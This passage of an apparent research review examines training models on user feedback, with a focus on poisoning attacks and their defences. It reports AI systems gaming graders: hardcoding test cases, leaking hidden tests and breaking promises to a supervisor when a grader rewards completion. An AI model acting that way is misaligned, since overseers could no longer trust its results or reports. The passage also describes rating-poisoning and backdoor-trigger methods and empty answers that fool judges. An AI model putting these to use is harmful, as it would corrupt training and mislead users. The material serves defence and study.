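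When user verdicts are scarce, a system can also get several training examples from each one. In Tan and colleagues' method, the user judges one attempt, and the system later repeats the task several times in a saved copy of the workspace. The model scores these extra attempts itself, using a rubric built from the user's verdict, and trains on them. This improved the model more than training on the single attempt did. However, the simulated users in the experiment knew the criteria for each task, so their verdicts were better informed than most customers' would be.

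### Admitting part of a message

A rule can also accept only part of a message. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each follow-up into points and compare each one with the original request. A point that any valid answer would have to satisfy, such as a factual correction, changes the model's default behaviour. An optional refinement, such as a request for a cooking analogy, trains a second adapter that learns when such a refinement is called for. The method does not train on unrelated requests or ambiguous remarks.

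In real conversations, about 19% of the points were requirements, 43% were refinements and 38% contained nothing useful to learn. A rule that accepted whole messages would have let through much of that last group. When the researchers stopped splitting messages, a 14-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 69.7% to 67.9%, a small change but in the expected direction.

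Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on users' follow-up messages without first selecting which ones to use. They show the model the follow-up and measure how this changes the probability of each token in its original answer. If a token's probability was $p$ without the follow-up and is $q$ with it, the training signal for that token is $\log(q/p)$. Training makes the token more likely when the signal is positive and less likely when it is negative. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and objects. The objection makes the extra words less likely, so training discourages them but leaves the "yes" alone. A follow-up unrelated to the answer should barely change the probabilities, so it should have little effect on training.

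Training on 14,000 real conversations raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of another model. A 4-billion-parameter model gained more on that test but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The method does not require sorting messages into good and bad, but it still relies on users noticing what went wrong. If a user sincerely thanks the model for a wrong answer, the message contains nothing that would lower the probability the model assigns to that answer.

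### What the user cannot see

On WebShop, the simulated shopper always knew whether the purchase was right. A customer on τ²-bench sees only the conversation, not the database that would show whether the agent charged the wrong card or failed to cancel a flight.

Kongsilp ran the two-question reader on this benchmark for 30 days. The reader correctly identified customers' sincere thanks, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. In one, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their flights. The agent did not complete the task, but the customer thanked it in French and English, and the reader gave the top score with a confidence of 0.99. Over the 30 days, the larger model's exam score fell from 23% to 4%.

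A check made before any training showed that the approval signal could be misleading. In retail conversations, the reader found approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures, which is usable. In airline conversations, it found approval after 6% of successes and 30% of failures, so approval there was evidence that the agent had failed. One likely reason is that some airline tasks require the agent to refuse what the customer wants, and customers rarely thank an agent for refusing. By the analysis in *Rate or Fate?*, training on such a signal makes wrong behaviour spread, and reading the customer's words more strictly cannot fix this.

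Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, explain that when people see only part of what a system did, they rate what they believe happened, so training favours whatever looks best to them. In their example, an agent installing software can show an error message or hide it. If the user takes the absence of errors for success, hiding the message earns the higher rating. They prove that, under their assumptions, an agent that is optimal for such ratings but not for the user's real interests must either make its work look better than it is or spend effort on impressing the user at the expense of the task.

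Sometimes the developer can wait to collect a rating until the user has seen the result. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping assistant on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after the buyer had learned how the purchase turned out. A language model supplied the training ratings and the outcomes, but in the final test 200 people rated the assistants, found out whether the product they had bought met their requirements, and rated the assistants again.

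The assistant trained on immediate ratings scored 3.74 out of 5 at first and 2.65 once people knew the outcome, while the other assistant scored 3.69 and then 3.71. People regretted their decision in 64% of cases with the first assistant and 23% with the second. Immediate ratings alone would have made the two look about equal, with the worse assistant slightly ahead.

### Correct examples can still narrow the model

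The τ²-bench runs judged by the true outcome accepted only successful conversations as training examples, yet their overall scores also fell. The larger model's completion rate on exam tasks rose from 28% to 35% for airline, but fell from 11% to 6% for retail and from 32% to 10% for telecom, which it never practised.

The likely cause is an imbalance in the examples. Keeping only successful attempts gives a model the most practice on tasks it can already do. About 72% of the examples came from airline tasks because the model succeeded at those more often, even though retail had more than twice as many training tasks.

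Because the exams were small, Kongsilp treats changes of less than about 10 points as noise, including the airline and retail results. The telecom decline is harder to dismiss because it appeared in all six runs judged by the true outcome, across both model sizes. But there were no runs without training on this benchmark for comparison. Nobody has tested whether balancing the examples across task types would prevent the narrowing.

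### How far the results carry

Kongsilp reports a correlation of −0.81 between the share of failures among a run's examples and its score on day 14, across 97 WebShop runs. This correlation is partly circular, because a collapsed model produces only failures, which fill its later batches. The first night gives cleaner evidence, since all runs start from about the same level. Of the 20 WebShop runs that used a reader, seven accepted a failure as a training example that night, and six of those ended with scores between 0 and 3. None of the other 13 collapsed, although one never accepted any examples and ended at 6.

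The models were very small, and a larger one might judge itself better. Most conditions had only three to five runs, so one collapse could shift an average by ten points or more. The self-judging and reader-based runs could retry rejected WebShop attempts, while those judged by the true outcome could not, so the judge was not the only difference between them. The test of the two-question reader was not fully independent, because Kongsilp built that reader after seeing the earlier one fail, and its labelling guide contained an example almost identical to the give-up that had caused that failure. Kongsilp is the sole author, and Kongsilp's employer, Decentralized Science, paid for the study and owns the code. The code and data are public, so others can check the results.

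Kongsilp's users were all simulated. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The simulated customers were more cooperative than the people and gave higher ratings, so real customers might thank a failing agent less often than Kongsilp's did, though they could not see the database either. Li and colleagues found that simulated users gave fully usable feedback on 97.0% of tasks and real users on only 50.4%, so a strict rule may leave even fewer examples in a real product.

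### A working rule

The developer should first establish whether users can check the result before they react. If they can, the developer should train on outputs that users clearly judge, for example with specific praise, and give less weight to a plain "ok" or a request that builds on the output. The developer should leave out thanks for the effort, reluctant acceptance, sarcasm, silence and unexplained departures, rather than count them as negative. Users may also like harmful outputs, so the developer needs a separate filter to catch these.

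When users can't see the work, as with database changes and background tasks, or can't judge its value until later, as with advice, their reactions should become training examples only if there is also an outcome to check. Depending on the product, the outcome might be the final state of a record, a test result, or whether the customer returned the item. Outcome checks work best alongside the user's verdict because they can miss things that users care about. Zhou and colleagues found that τ-bench's database check had little to do with how people rated the service.

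Checking every outcome may cost too much. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, correct labels for 20% of the problems were enough to prevent collapse, but only when the researchers chose which problems to label instead of picking them at random. The first updates need the most checking because they use the fewest examples. Before each update, the developer can have someone inspect a sample of the admitted outputs to estimate their precision for each type of task. The developer can then postpone training on any type with too low a precision or too few examples.

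## Keeping hostile and careless ratings out

Even a careful reading of users' reactions assumes that users mean what they say. A company might poison a chatbot's feedback with ratings meant to make it recommend the company's products, and a prankster might do the same to make it repeat a lie. Other users do damage unintentionally by pressing buttons at random or approving everything.

### What an attacker controls

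An attacker who controls only ratings, such as a dishonest annotator working through a queue of answers, can approve bad outputs and reject good ones, but can rate only the outputs that other people's prompts produce. An ordinary chatbot user also writes the prompts, so they can steer the model towards the output they want to reward.

An attacker who writes whole training examples, including the answers, has the most power. Attackers usually need access to a dataset to do this, but some feedback loops give users nearly the same power. In Dong and colleagues' code-completion system, for example, a programmer who leaves insecure code in a file writes the training target. Methods that rewrite an answer in response to a complaint also let an attacker's words influence the text the model learns from.

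### Tay and BlenderBot 3

The attack on Microsoft's Tay is the best-known attack on a chatbot that learned from the public, but it is poorly documented. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, saying that it would learn from talking to people. Users soon got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets. The company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability.

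Tay posted many of its offensive tweets because users told it to repeat their words, and outsiders don't know whether this ability was built in or learned. The incident is good evidence that people will attack a public chatbot within hours, but weak evidence about feedback poisoning, because nobody has shown that the attack changed the model's weights.

In 2022 Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States, partly to study how a model could keep improving by talking with the public. The project's report, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), lists learning algorithms that can withstand adversarial users as a requirement. Paid workers reviewed a sample of the public's messages and judged 31% to be poor quality. They judged 42% of those, or about 13% of the sample, to be rude or inappropriate.

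Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways to separate helpful users from trolls. They trained a small classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using 200 labelled messages from about 20 simulated users, half of them trolls. To find bad labels, they trained models on part of the data, predicted the labels of the rest, and compared the predictions with the users' labels. One filter removed every example where the two labels differed. Another first removed users whose labels differed from the predictions too often, then removed any remaining examples where the labels differed. The table gives the classifier's error rate on clean test messages.

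| What the trolls did | No filter | Remove single examples | Remove users, then examples | Remove exactly the bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trolls, honest users only | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Reversed 80% of their labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Chose 80% of their labels at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Marked everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Sent only subtly unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

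Filtering by user as well as by example helped against trolls who deliberately reversed labels, because a troll's other labels are evidence about the one in question. Careless users who labelled at random did less damage, and the simpler filter handled them just as well. Against the trolls, the combined filter found 83% of the bad examples, but it also removed many good ones, and only 54% of the examples it removed were bad.

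Both filters made things worse when trolls sent only subtly unsafe messages and marked them safe. Ju and colleagues suggest that this happened partly because there were no correctly labelled messages of that kind. A filter that relies on honest users to contradict the trolls can do little on a subject that only trolls have rated.

The researchers also tried the approach on 527 messages from BlenderBot 3's conversations. As before, taking a user's other messages into account made the bad ones easier to find. This test covered bad messages, not false ratings, and the study did not follow a model through repeated updates.

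### What an ordinary user can change

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues at MIT, 2025) studies an attacker with no more access than any other customer. The attacker can write prompts and rate answers, but can't edit the answers or the training data. They prompt the model to produce a chosen statement, then rate it favourably. The researchers simulated the resulting logs and used them to train open models with about 7 billion weights, mostly with KTO, a method that learns from ratings of individual answers.

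In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned 200 of 2,000 ratings. One false claim described an invented animal, the "wag". The model chose this claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the attack and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the type of prompt the attacker used. When the attacker directly controlled the training examples, the figure was 97%.

False financial news spread in a similar way, and the model chose it 80.7% of the time after the attack. When Hillel and colleagues mixed only 100 poisoned ratings with 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, which was 39 percentage points more than the 34% without any poisoning.

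The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, which is how people normally use a chatbot. Even with 2,000 poisoned ratings in a set of 5,000, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time.

Insecure code was the exception. After only 200 poisoned ratings, 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended coding tasks turned off a security check on web connections. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model has already learned to do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it has learned. If so, attackers are more likely to succeed by reinforcing a model's existing bad behavior than by teaching it invented facts.

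The training method also mattered. With DPO, which learns from pairs of responses, the reported effect was 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. The researchers call this comparable to the KTO result, but it is far smaller than 51% or 65%. They also note that commercial developers may have safeguards their experiments lacked. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed in any of the main experiments, so a developer who relied on such a test would have missed the attack.

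An attacker who can insert whole pairs has an easier job. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added pairs that favoured answers praising or criticising a chosen target, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer. When they added 2,000 pairs to one dataset of 44,000, the resulting reward model preferred the planted kind of answer to the one people had originally chosen 88% of the time on average, compared with 22% for a clean reward model. Its accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72%. In most experiments, one round of training against a poisoned reward model was enough to double how often the language model produced the planted kind of answer.

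### Why the number of poisoned ratings can matter more than their share

It seems natural to expect that enough honest feedback will drown out a few hostile ratings. A simplified calculation shows why it may not. Suppose training makes one pass over $N$ clean and $K$ poisoned ratings, in batches of $B$ with step size $\eta$. Each poisoned rating pushes the model towards a false claim with strength $g$, and the clean ratings have nothing to do with that claim. An average step then moves the model towards the claim by $\eta gK/(N+K)$, and the pass takes $(N+K)/B$ steps, so the total movement is

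$$\frac{N+K}{B}\times\frac{\eta gK}{N+K}=\frac{\eta gK}{B}$$

The number of clean ratings cancels out because adding more weakens the poison in each step but increases the number of steps by the same factor. Hillel and colleagues propose a similar explanation for their results: poisoned ratings all push in one direction, while most clean feedback pushes in unrelated ones.

Larger experiments support this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and planted documents in the training data that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They then fine-tuned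 a finished chatbot on data that included examples in which a trigger phrase unlocked harmful answers. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

The attackers in those experiments wrote whole examples and used triggers that never appeared in the clean data, so none of that data opposed them. If $M$ honest users rate the same claim and each opposes the attacker with strength $h$, the total movement becomes $\eta(gK-hM)/B$, and the attacker needs $gK > hM$ to prevail. A KL penalty also reduces the change.

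Some theoretical work finds that attackers need far more data. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, describe an analysis by Nika and colleagues in which the number of injected pairs must grow in proportion to the dataset. They also prove a lower bound of their own for an attacker who can only reverse labels. It applies to DPO on log-linear models, which score an output by a weighted sum of fixed features. To make training end at a chosen target model, the attacker must reverse at least

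$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

labels, where $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert$ measures how strongly the clean data as a whole pulls the model away from that target. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the pull averages 0.01 per clean pair. With 10,000 pairs, the total pull is 100 and the attacker needs at least 500 reversals. With 100,000 pairs, the minimum is 5,000.

The two sets of results are consistent if clean data counteracts attempts to shift a model's overall behaviour to a chosen target, but not attempts to plant one narrow behaviour that honest users never rate. The first kind of attack has to overcome the clean data's influence, which grows with the dataset, while the second meets almost no opposition. A feedback loop is therefore likely to be safest on popular subjects and most exposed on obscure ones, such as a small company's reputation or a rarely used software library.

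The effects of poisoned data may also fade. In another test by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison. Later update cycles might similarly weaken behaviour planted through ratings, unless the attacker keeps rating.

### Account checks and limits

If an attack's success depends on the number of hostile ratings, the developer can start by limiting how many ratings each account contributes to training. In an invented example, 20,000 honest users of a product leave 69,000 ratings in a month. Of these, 16,000 users leave one rating each, 3,000 leave five, 900 leave 20, and 100 enthusiasts leave 200 each. An attacker wants to get 200 ratings into training, the number used in Hillel and colleagues' main experiments.

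| Monthly limit per account | Accounts the attacker needs | Honest ratings kept | Honest ratings discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 69,000 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 51,000 | 18,000 (26%) |
| 5 | 40 | 36,000 | 33,000 (48%) |
| 1 | 200 | 20,000 | 49,000 (71%) |

A limit of five discards almost half of the honest ratings, and an attacker with 40 accounts can still get through. If accounts are free, a script might create 40 in an afternoon. If only subscribers paying $20 a month can influence training, 40 accounts cost $800 and 200 cost $4,000. The limit works by increasing the number of accounts an attacker needs, so it achieves little unless the developer also makes accounts hard to get, for example by requiring payment, a verified phone number or several weeks of normal use. These checks also exclude honest newcomers and people who can't or won't pay.

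The period a rating limit covers matters as much as the number of ratings it allows. In a loop that updates every five hours, like Cursor's, an account allowed five ratings per update could submit 24 a day and reach 200 in just over eight days. The developer should count each account's ratings over weeks rather than per update.

Losing these honest ratings also does less harm than losing the same number from a wider group of people would. In this example, the 100 enthusiasts supply 29% of all the ratings, and without a limit the model would learn their tastes more than anyone else's. Peng and colleagues' results also support using a wide range of raters. A developer can also keep every rating but weight them so that an account with 200 ratings has the same total influence as one with five. This gives the attacker no extra influence, and the enthusiasts' feedback still covers the full range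 of their requests.

### Filters for suspicious ratings

A developer can leave out ratings on outputs that the user dictated. It can check whether the answer repeats a statement from the prompt, or whether the model would have given a similar answer to a plain version of the question. Both checks work only if the attacker has to put the content in the prompt, which is likely for an invented animal but less likely for insecure code, since a model sometimes writes that anyway. They would also exclude much honest feedback on translation, proofreading and role-play, where the answer is supposed to follow the user's text closely. Hillel and colleagues call for better cleaning of feedback data but do not test such a filter.

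Filters can also look for signs of coordination, such as accounts that were opened on the same day, share a payment card, or praise the same unusual claim within an hour. Careful attackers may not leave these signs, and honest users can produce similar clusters. After a bad update, thousands of people may complain about the same fault on the same morning, and a filter that deletes sudden clusters would delete their reports. Holding a cluster back from training until someone has read a sample of it is safer than deleting it.

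Requiring agreement between unrelated users is a stricter test. A live answer usually has only one reader, so the developer has to group similar answers and check whether people with no visible connection rated them the same way. If 1% of raters are hostile, the chance that three picked at random are all hostile is one in a million. But attackers choose what they rate, and on an obscure subject they may control all three accounts. The rule also discards honest feedback on rare languages and specialist work, where few other users can confirm a rating.

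Reading the rated text may not expose an attack. Baumgärtner and colleagues found their poisoned pairs hard to detect because the planted answers closely resembled the genuine ones. Using separate data for the reward model and for the language model's initial fine-tuning reduced the attack's effect, but it leaves the developer with less data for each.

### Checking ratings against a small trusted set

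Another defence starts with a few ratings that the developer has good reason to believe, for example because experts checked them. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use such a set to estimate how unreliable each of the other ratings is. For a given kind of answer, let $\mu$ be the chance that a good answer has a bad rating and $\nu$ the chance that a bad answer has a good one. If a share $s$ of such answers has good ratings, the share that is really good is

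$$\frac{s-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

Suppose 60% of the answers have a thumbs-up, but users wrongly give a thumbs-down to 10% of good answers ($\mu$) and a thumbs-up to 30% of bad ones ($\nu$). The true share of good answers is then $(0.6 - 0.3)/(1 - 0.1 - 0.3)$, or 50%. CleanRM trains a small network to estimate $\mu$ and $\nu$ for each answer by making the corrected ratings resemble the trusted ratings of similar answers. It then uses these estimates to correct the reward model's training loss.

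The researchers reserved 5% of the training data as the trusted set, corrupted the rest, and measured how well the reward model predicted clean ratings. They used $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. On three datasets, CleanRM raised $R^2$ from −0.19 to 0.34, from 0.38 to 0.48, and from 0.65 to 0.80. The best competing results were 0.29, 0.47 and 0.77. On HarmBench, which tests models with harmful requests, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.79 for safety when trained against the corrected reward model and 0.67 when trained against the uncorrected one.

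Pan and colleagues got these figures by simulating noise, not a deliberate attack. They reversed labels at random, with probabilities based on another reward model's predictions. A real attacker can concentrate on a subject that the trusted set doesn't cover, where CleanRM has no similar answers to compare with. The correction also requires $\mu+\nu$ to be below 1, so it fails wherever hostile ratings are so common that a thumbs-up is no longer evidence of a good answer. Developers would need to keep adding trusted ratings on subjects where the feedback has suddenly changed, and expert checking is expensive.

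### Training that tolerates some false labels

A developer can also limit the harm done by hostile ratings that get through. One approach is to estimate how much each item would change the model, then remove the most influential items or give them less weight. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) does this for DPO, assuming that an attacker has reversed at most $K$ labels.

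In a log-linear model, reversing a pair's label changes the training gradient by a fixed amount, $\beta$ times the difference between the two outputs' features. The size of this change is the same whichever output the label favours, so the developer can calculate before training how much harm each reversal could do, without knowing which labels are false. One version of the method, Trim-K, removes the $K$ pairs whose reversal could do the most harm. A softer version keeps them at reduced weight.

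The main test used 160,000 training pairs from Reddit, with 30% of the labels (48,000) reversed. The researchers call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice. They used KL divergence to measure how far each resulting model was from one trained on clean labels, where 0 means no difference. When the attacker reversed the most influential pairs, the distance was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for the softer version and 0.018 for Trim-K.

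That attack suits Trim-K perfectly, because the pairs Trim-K removes are the ones the attacker chose. The gain was much smaller against an attack that aimed for a particular target model. DPO with an extra penalty for moving away from the starting point ended at a distance of 0.130, and adding Trim-K reduced the distance by about 9%, to 0.118.

Trim-K always discards the $K$ pairs whose two outputs differ most, so the developer loses clean data even when no one has attacked. Those pairs may also be the most informative. The mathematical guarantee no longer holds if $K$ is too low, but raising it too far discards more good data. In further tests, versions with the extra penalty beat ordinary DPO when the attacker reversed 20% to 30% of labels, but for smaller attacks the defence could do more harm than the attack.

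The developer can use a per-account limit to choose $K$. If an attacker could plausibly control 400 accounts and each can contribute five labels, $K$ is 2,000. In the invented product, 36,000 ratings remain after a limit of five, so 2,000 would be under 6% of them, well below the range where Trim-K clearly helped. Trim-K would also need pairs, which are scarce in live feedback. Its guarantee covers log-linear models with reversed labels, so it does not extend to a large language model or to an attacker who writes the prompts.

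### Testing the defences

For most products, it makes sense to first make accounts hard to fake, then limit each account's influence over a long period, and then hold suspicious clusters for review. Experts should first check ratings on subjects that few honest users rate. The developer can then test these defences by having staff use test accounts to try to plant a harmless invented fact and a minor coding habit. Staff can count how many of their ratings pass the filters and train a private copy of the model on those ratings. They should test that copy with open-ended questions about the planted material, because general benchmarks did not detect such material in Hillel and colleagues' experiments.

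The developer should also record which account each rating came from and which updates used it. If an attack succeeds, restoring an earlier version of the model removes the damage only until the next update, unless the developer can also find the attacker's ratings and delete them from the training data.

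## Checking the automated graders

Limits on accounts don't address mistakes in an automated grader. Graders often supply far more training scores than people do, because human ratings are rare and slow. Some training methods also need scores that users could not provide. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. With 1,000 tasks and 16 attempts at each, one round needs 16,000 scores, but a user normally sees only one attempt per task.

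An automated grader tends to make the same mistake on the same kind of output, so training can make that output more common with every update. Careless people's mistakes are scattered and partly cancel out.

### Four kinds of grader

| Grader | What it sees | What it misses | How its errors enter training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable test | What the code does on the tested inputs | Untested behaviour, readability, whether the user wanted this at all | Code that passes for the wrong reason becomes more likely |
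| Reward model | The request and the output | Facts it cannot check, and kinds of output missing from its training comparisons | The raters' tastes and mistakes spread to every output it scores |
| Separate language-model judge | The request, the output, and any rubric or correct answer the developer supplies | Errors beyond its own ability, and sometimes the absence of any answer | Its liking for a style or phrase becomes part of the reward |
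| The model itself | The same text, with the same knowledge that produced it | Mistakes it believes | Confident errors earn reward, and each update changes the grader too |

Executable tests give the strongest evidence because they run the work, but they check only what somebody thought to test. If the tests use three lists, a function that should sort any list can pass by returning three stored answers. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists this trick, known as hardcoding test cases, among the things that current AI systems routinely do to score well. Hiding the tests only partly solves the problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden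 tests.

A reward model can score any text, but only by how closely it resembles what people liked before. For this reason, Meta's model for predicting heart reactions gave low scores to proper refusals. A language-model judge is more flexible because the developer can change its criteria by rewriting its instructions, but it can miss real corrections.

### Length, confidence and style

A grader that cannot tell whether an answer is right can still score it on length, layout and tone. Longer answers often cover more, and people who know a subject often sound confident, so a grader can learn to reward length and confidence without anyone intending it. Training amplifies even a small bonus. If a grader adds 0.2 points to an answer for padding and the penalty strength $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal trade-off between reward and KL penalty multiplies the odds of the padded version over the plain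 one by about 7.4.

Automated graders have favored longer answers enough that the AlpacaEval benchmark changed its scoring in version 2.0 to reduce the effect. A developer can measure this and similar biases in their own grader with pairs of answers that differ in one respect. For example, one version might add three sentences of padding or omit an honest "I'm not certain". The grader should give no extra credit for padding, and it should never score a confident wrong answer above a hesitant right one.

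### Judges that favour related models

Language-model judges tend to favour their own writing, a bias called self-preference. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that the bias can extend to other models trained on the judge's writing. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts and trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the copies against each other.

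The preference leakage score measures how much better a copy does under the judge that wrote its training data. If a copy wins 60% of comparisons under that judge and 40% under the other, its average is 50%, and 60% is 20% above that average. The score averages this excess over the two copies in a pair. With Mistral 7B as the small model, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o and Llama may still be biased, because two judges with the same preferences would each favour the other's copy as much as its own.

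For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4o. It was 2.8% when the judge came from an older series by the same company, such as GPT-3.5. The score also depended on the training method, and was 5.2% when the large models only chose between existing answers and the small model learned from those choices through DPO.

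The judges did little better than chance at recognising the copies' answers, yet a small classifier identified which copy had written an answer 82.4% of the time. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for one pair of judges from 17.5% to 9.0%. Much of the bias therefore seems to come from stylistic habits that the judge responds to without identifying their source.

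The score compares judges with each other, so it cannot show which one is right. To check that, Li and colleagues used comparisons that people had labelled. GPT-4 wrongly favoured answers from models trained on its outputs 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected them. Changing the judge's prompt did not help, but adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

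Live feedback loops easily create this situation. DRIFT and similar methods have a model write better answers to replace the ones users complained about. If the same model or a closely related one then judges the update, the update will probably look better than it is. The bias grew with the share of model-written data, and the experiments found no share small enough to be safe.

### High scores for empty answers

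Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a more basic fault when one of their training runs collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The model in training ended up answering with just openers of fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting them.

The researchers then gave various judges ten empty answers, including a blank space and the word "Solution" in four languages. Every judge had the correct answer to compare with. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted the empty answers on questions from many subjects.

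| Judge | Average acceptance | Worst of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Omni-Judge, a model trained for grading | 19.6% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues' retrained 7B judge | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A larger judge was not always safer, since the 72-billion-weight Qwen model did far worse than the 7-billion one. A low rate on one set of questions also did not guarantee a low rate on another. On a different set, o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time. Newer judges may reject these particular phrases, but a developer can check in a few minutes by submitting them.

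Zhao and colleagues retrained the judge on 160,000 ordinary grading examples plus 20,000 fragments labelled as wrong, each the first sentence of a model-written solution. The retrained judge also rejected empty answers that were not among those fragments, and it still agreed closely with people on normal answers (kappa 0.90). A larger version was less reliable, accepting a lone comma 5.1% of the time on one set of questions. Asking a judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several judgements, did not reliably help. Removing the question from the judge's prompt, so that it compared only the two answers, helped substantially.

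### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Contamination can also enter through data that looks harmless. Cloud and colleagues reported one way this happens, called subliminal learning, in 2025. A developer instructs one model to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and has it write something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes acquires the trait, although the data contains no reference to cats.

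*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that subliminal learning appears reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and that researchers have also found it in small Qwen and Gemma models. The paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a common way of training adapters. If that is right, loops that train an adapter for each customer would be more exposed than loops that change all the weights. But this explanation is hard to check for OpenAI's models, because those results came through a service that does not disclose how it trains them.

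In a feedback loop, the risk is greatest when the model learns from text the grader writes, such as a corrected answer, because a paragraph carries much more information than a number from 0 to 9. Reading the training data would not reveal this kind of contamination, so the developer has to test the updated model for traits that the data never mentions.

### Why a self-generated reward can rise while accuracy falls

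When a model grades its own work, a rising reward can mean that the work is improving or that the grading is becoming more generous. If the model is right in a share $p$ of cases and accepts a share $a$ of its right answers and $f$ of its wrong ones, its average reward is

$$R=pa+(1-p)f$$

A model that starts with $p=0.60$, $a=0.90$ and $f=0.30$ has an average reward of 0.66. If training lowers $p$ to 0.45 but raises $a$ to 0.95 and $f$ to 0.80, the reward rises to about 0.87 even though the model has become worse.

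Rewarding the most common answer can fail even if the grading rule never changes. If a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and one wrong answer 45% of the time, the wrong answer is rewarded. Training can then raise the reward from 45% to 100% by making the model give that answer every time. This explains how, in the run that Gupta and Joshi describe, reward kept rising while the share of correct rewards fell. It also explains why self-training can help at first. On questions where the right answer is already the most common, the same process makes the model more accurate.

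*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) shows that a self-generated reward may constrain a model very little. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, in 60 runs with GRPO. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9 without any criteria. Training directly rewarded it only for giving a valid number, not for choosing a high one. Even so, one resulting model called its answer a "complete and well-structured draft" deserving full marks. Other runs, given the same prompts in the same order, ended in word salad, political loyalty or claims of human-like feelings. Zhong calls this a toy project, and most of the prompts asked the model about itself, so there was often no right answer to base the grade on. However, Kongsilp's self-judging runs had objective tasks and still declined over a year.

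### Models that learn what the grader wants

The failures above can occur even when a model has no representation of the grader. A model can also represent the grader and adjust its behaviour to what it predicts the grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

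The researchers separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents claimed that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while the company's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents claimed the reverse. The researchers had to set the two authorities against each other because, in earlier trials, a model that learned what one authority wanted assumed that the others wanted the same.

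Both copies then promised a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and received a coding task that they could complete only by breaking the promise. The models came from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. At an early checkpoint, the copy that believed the grader wanted completion broke its promise 40% of the time, and the copy that believed the grader wanted honesty did so 24% of the time. At a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap between the copies also grew much larger in a second test, which tempted them to falsify a report.

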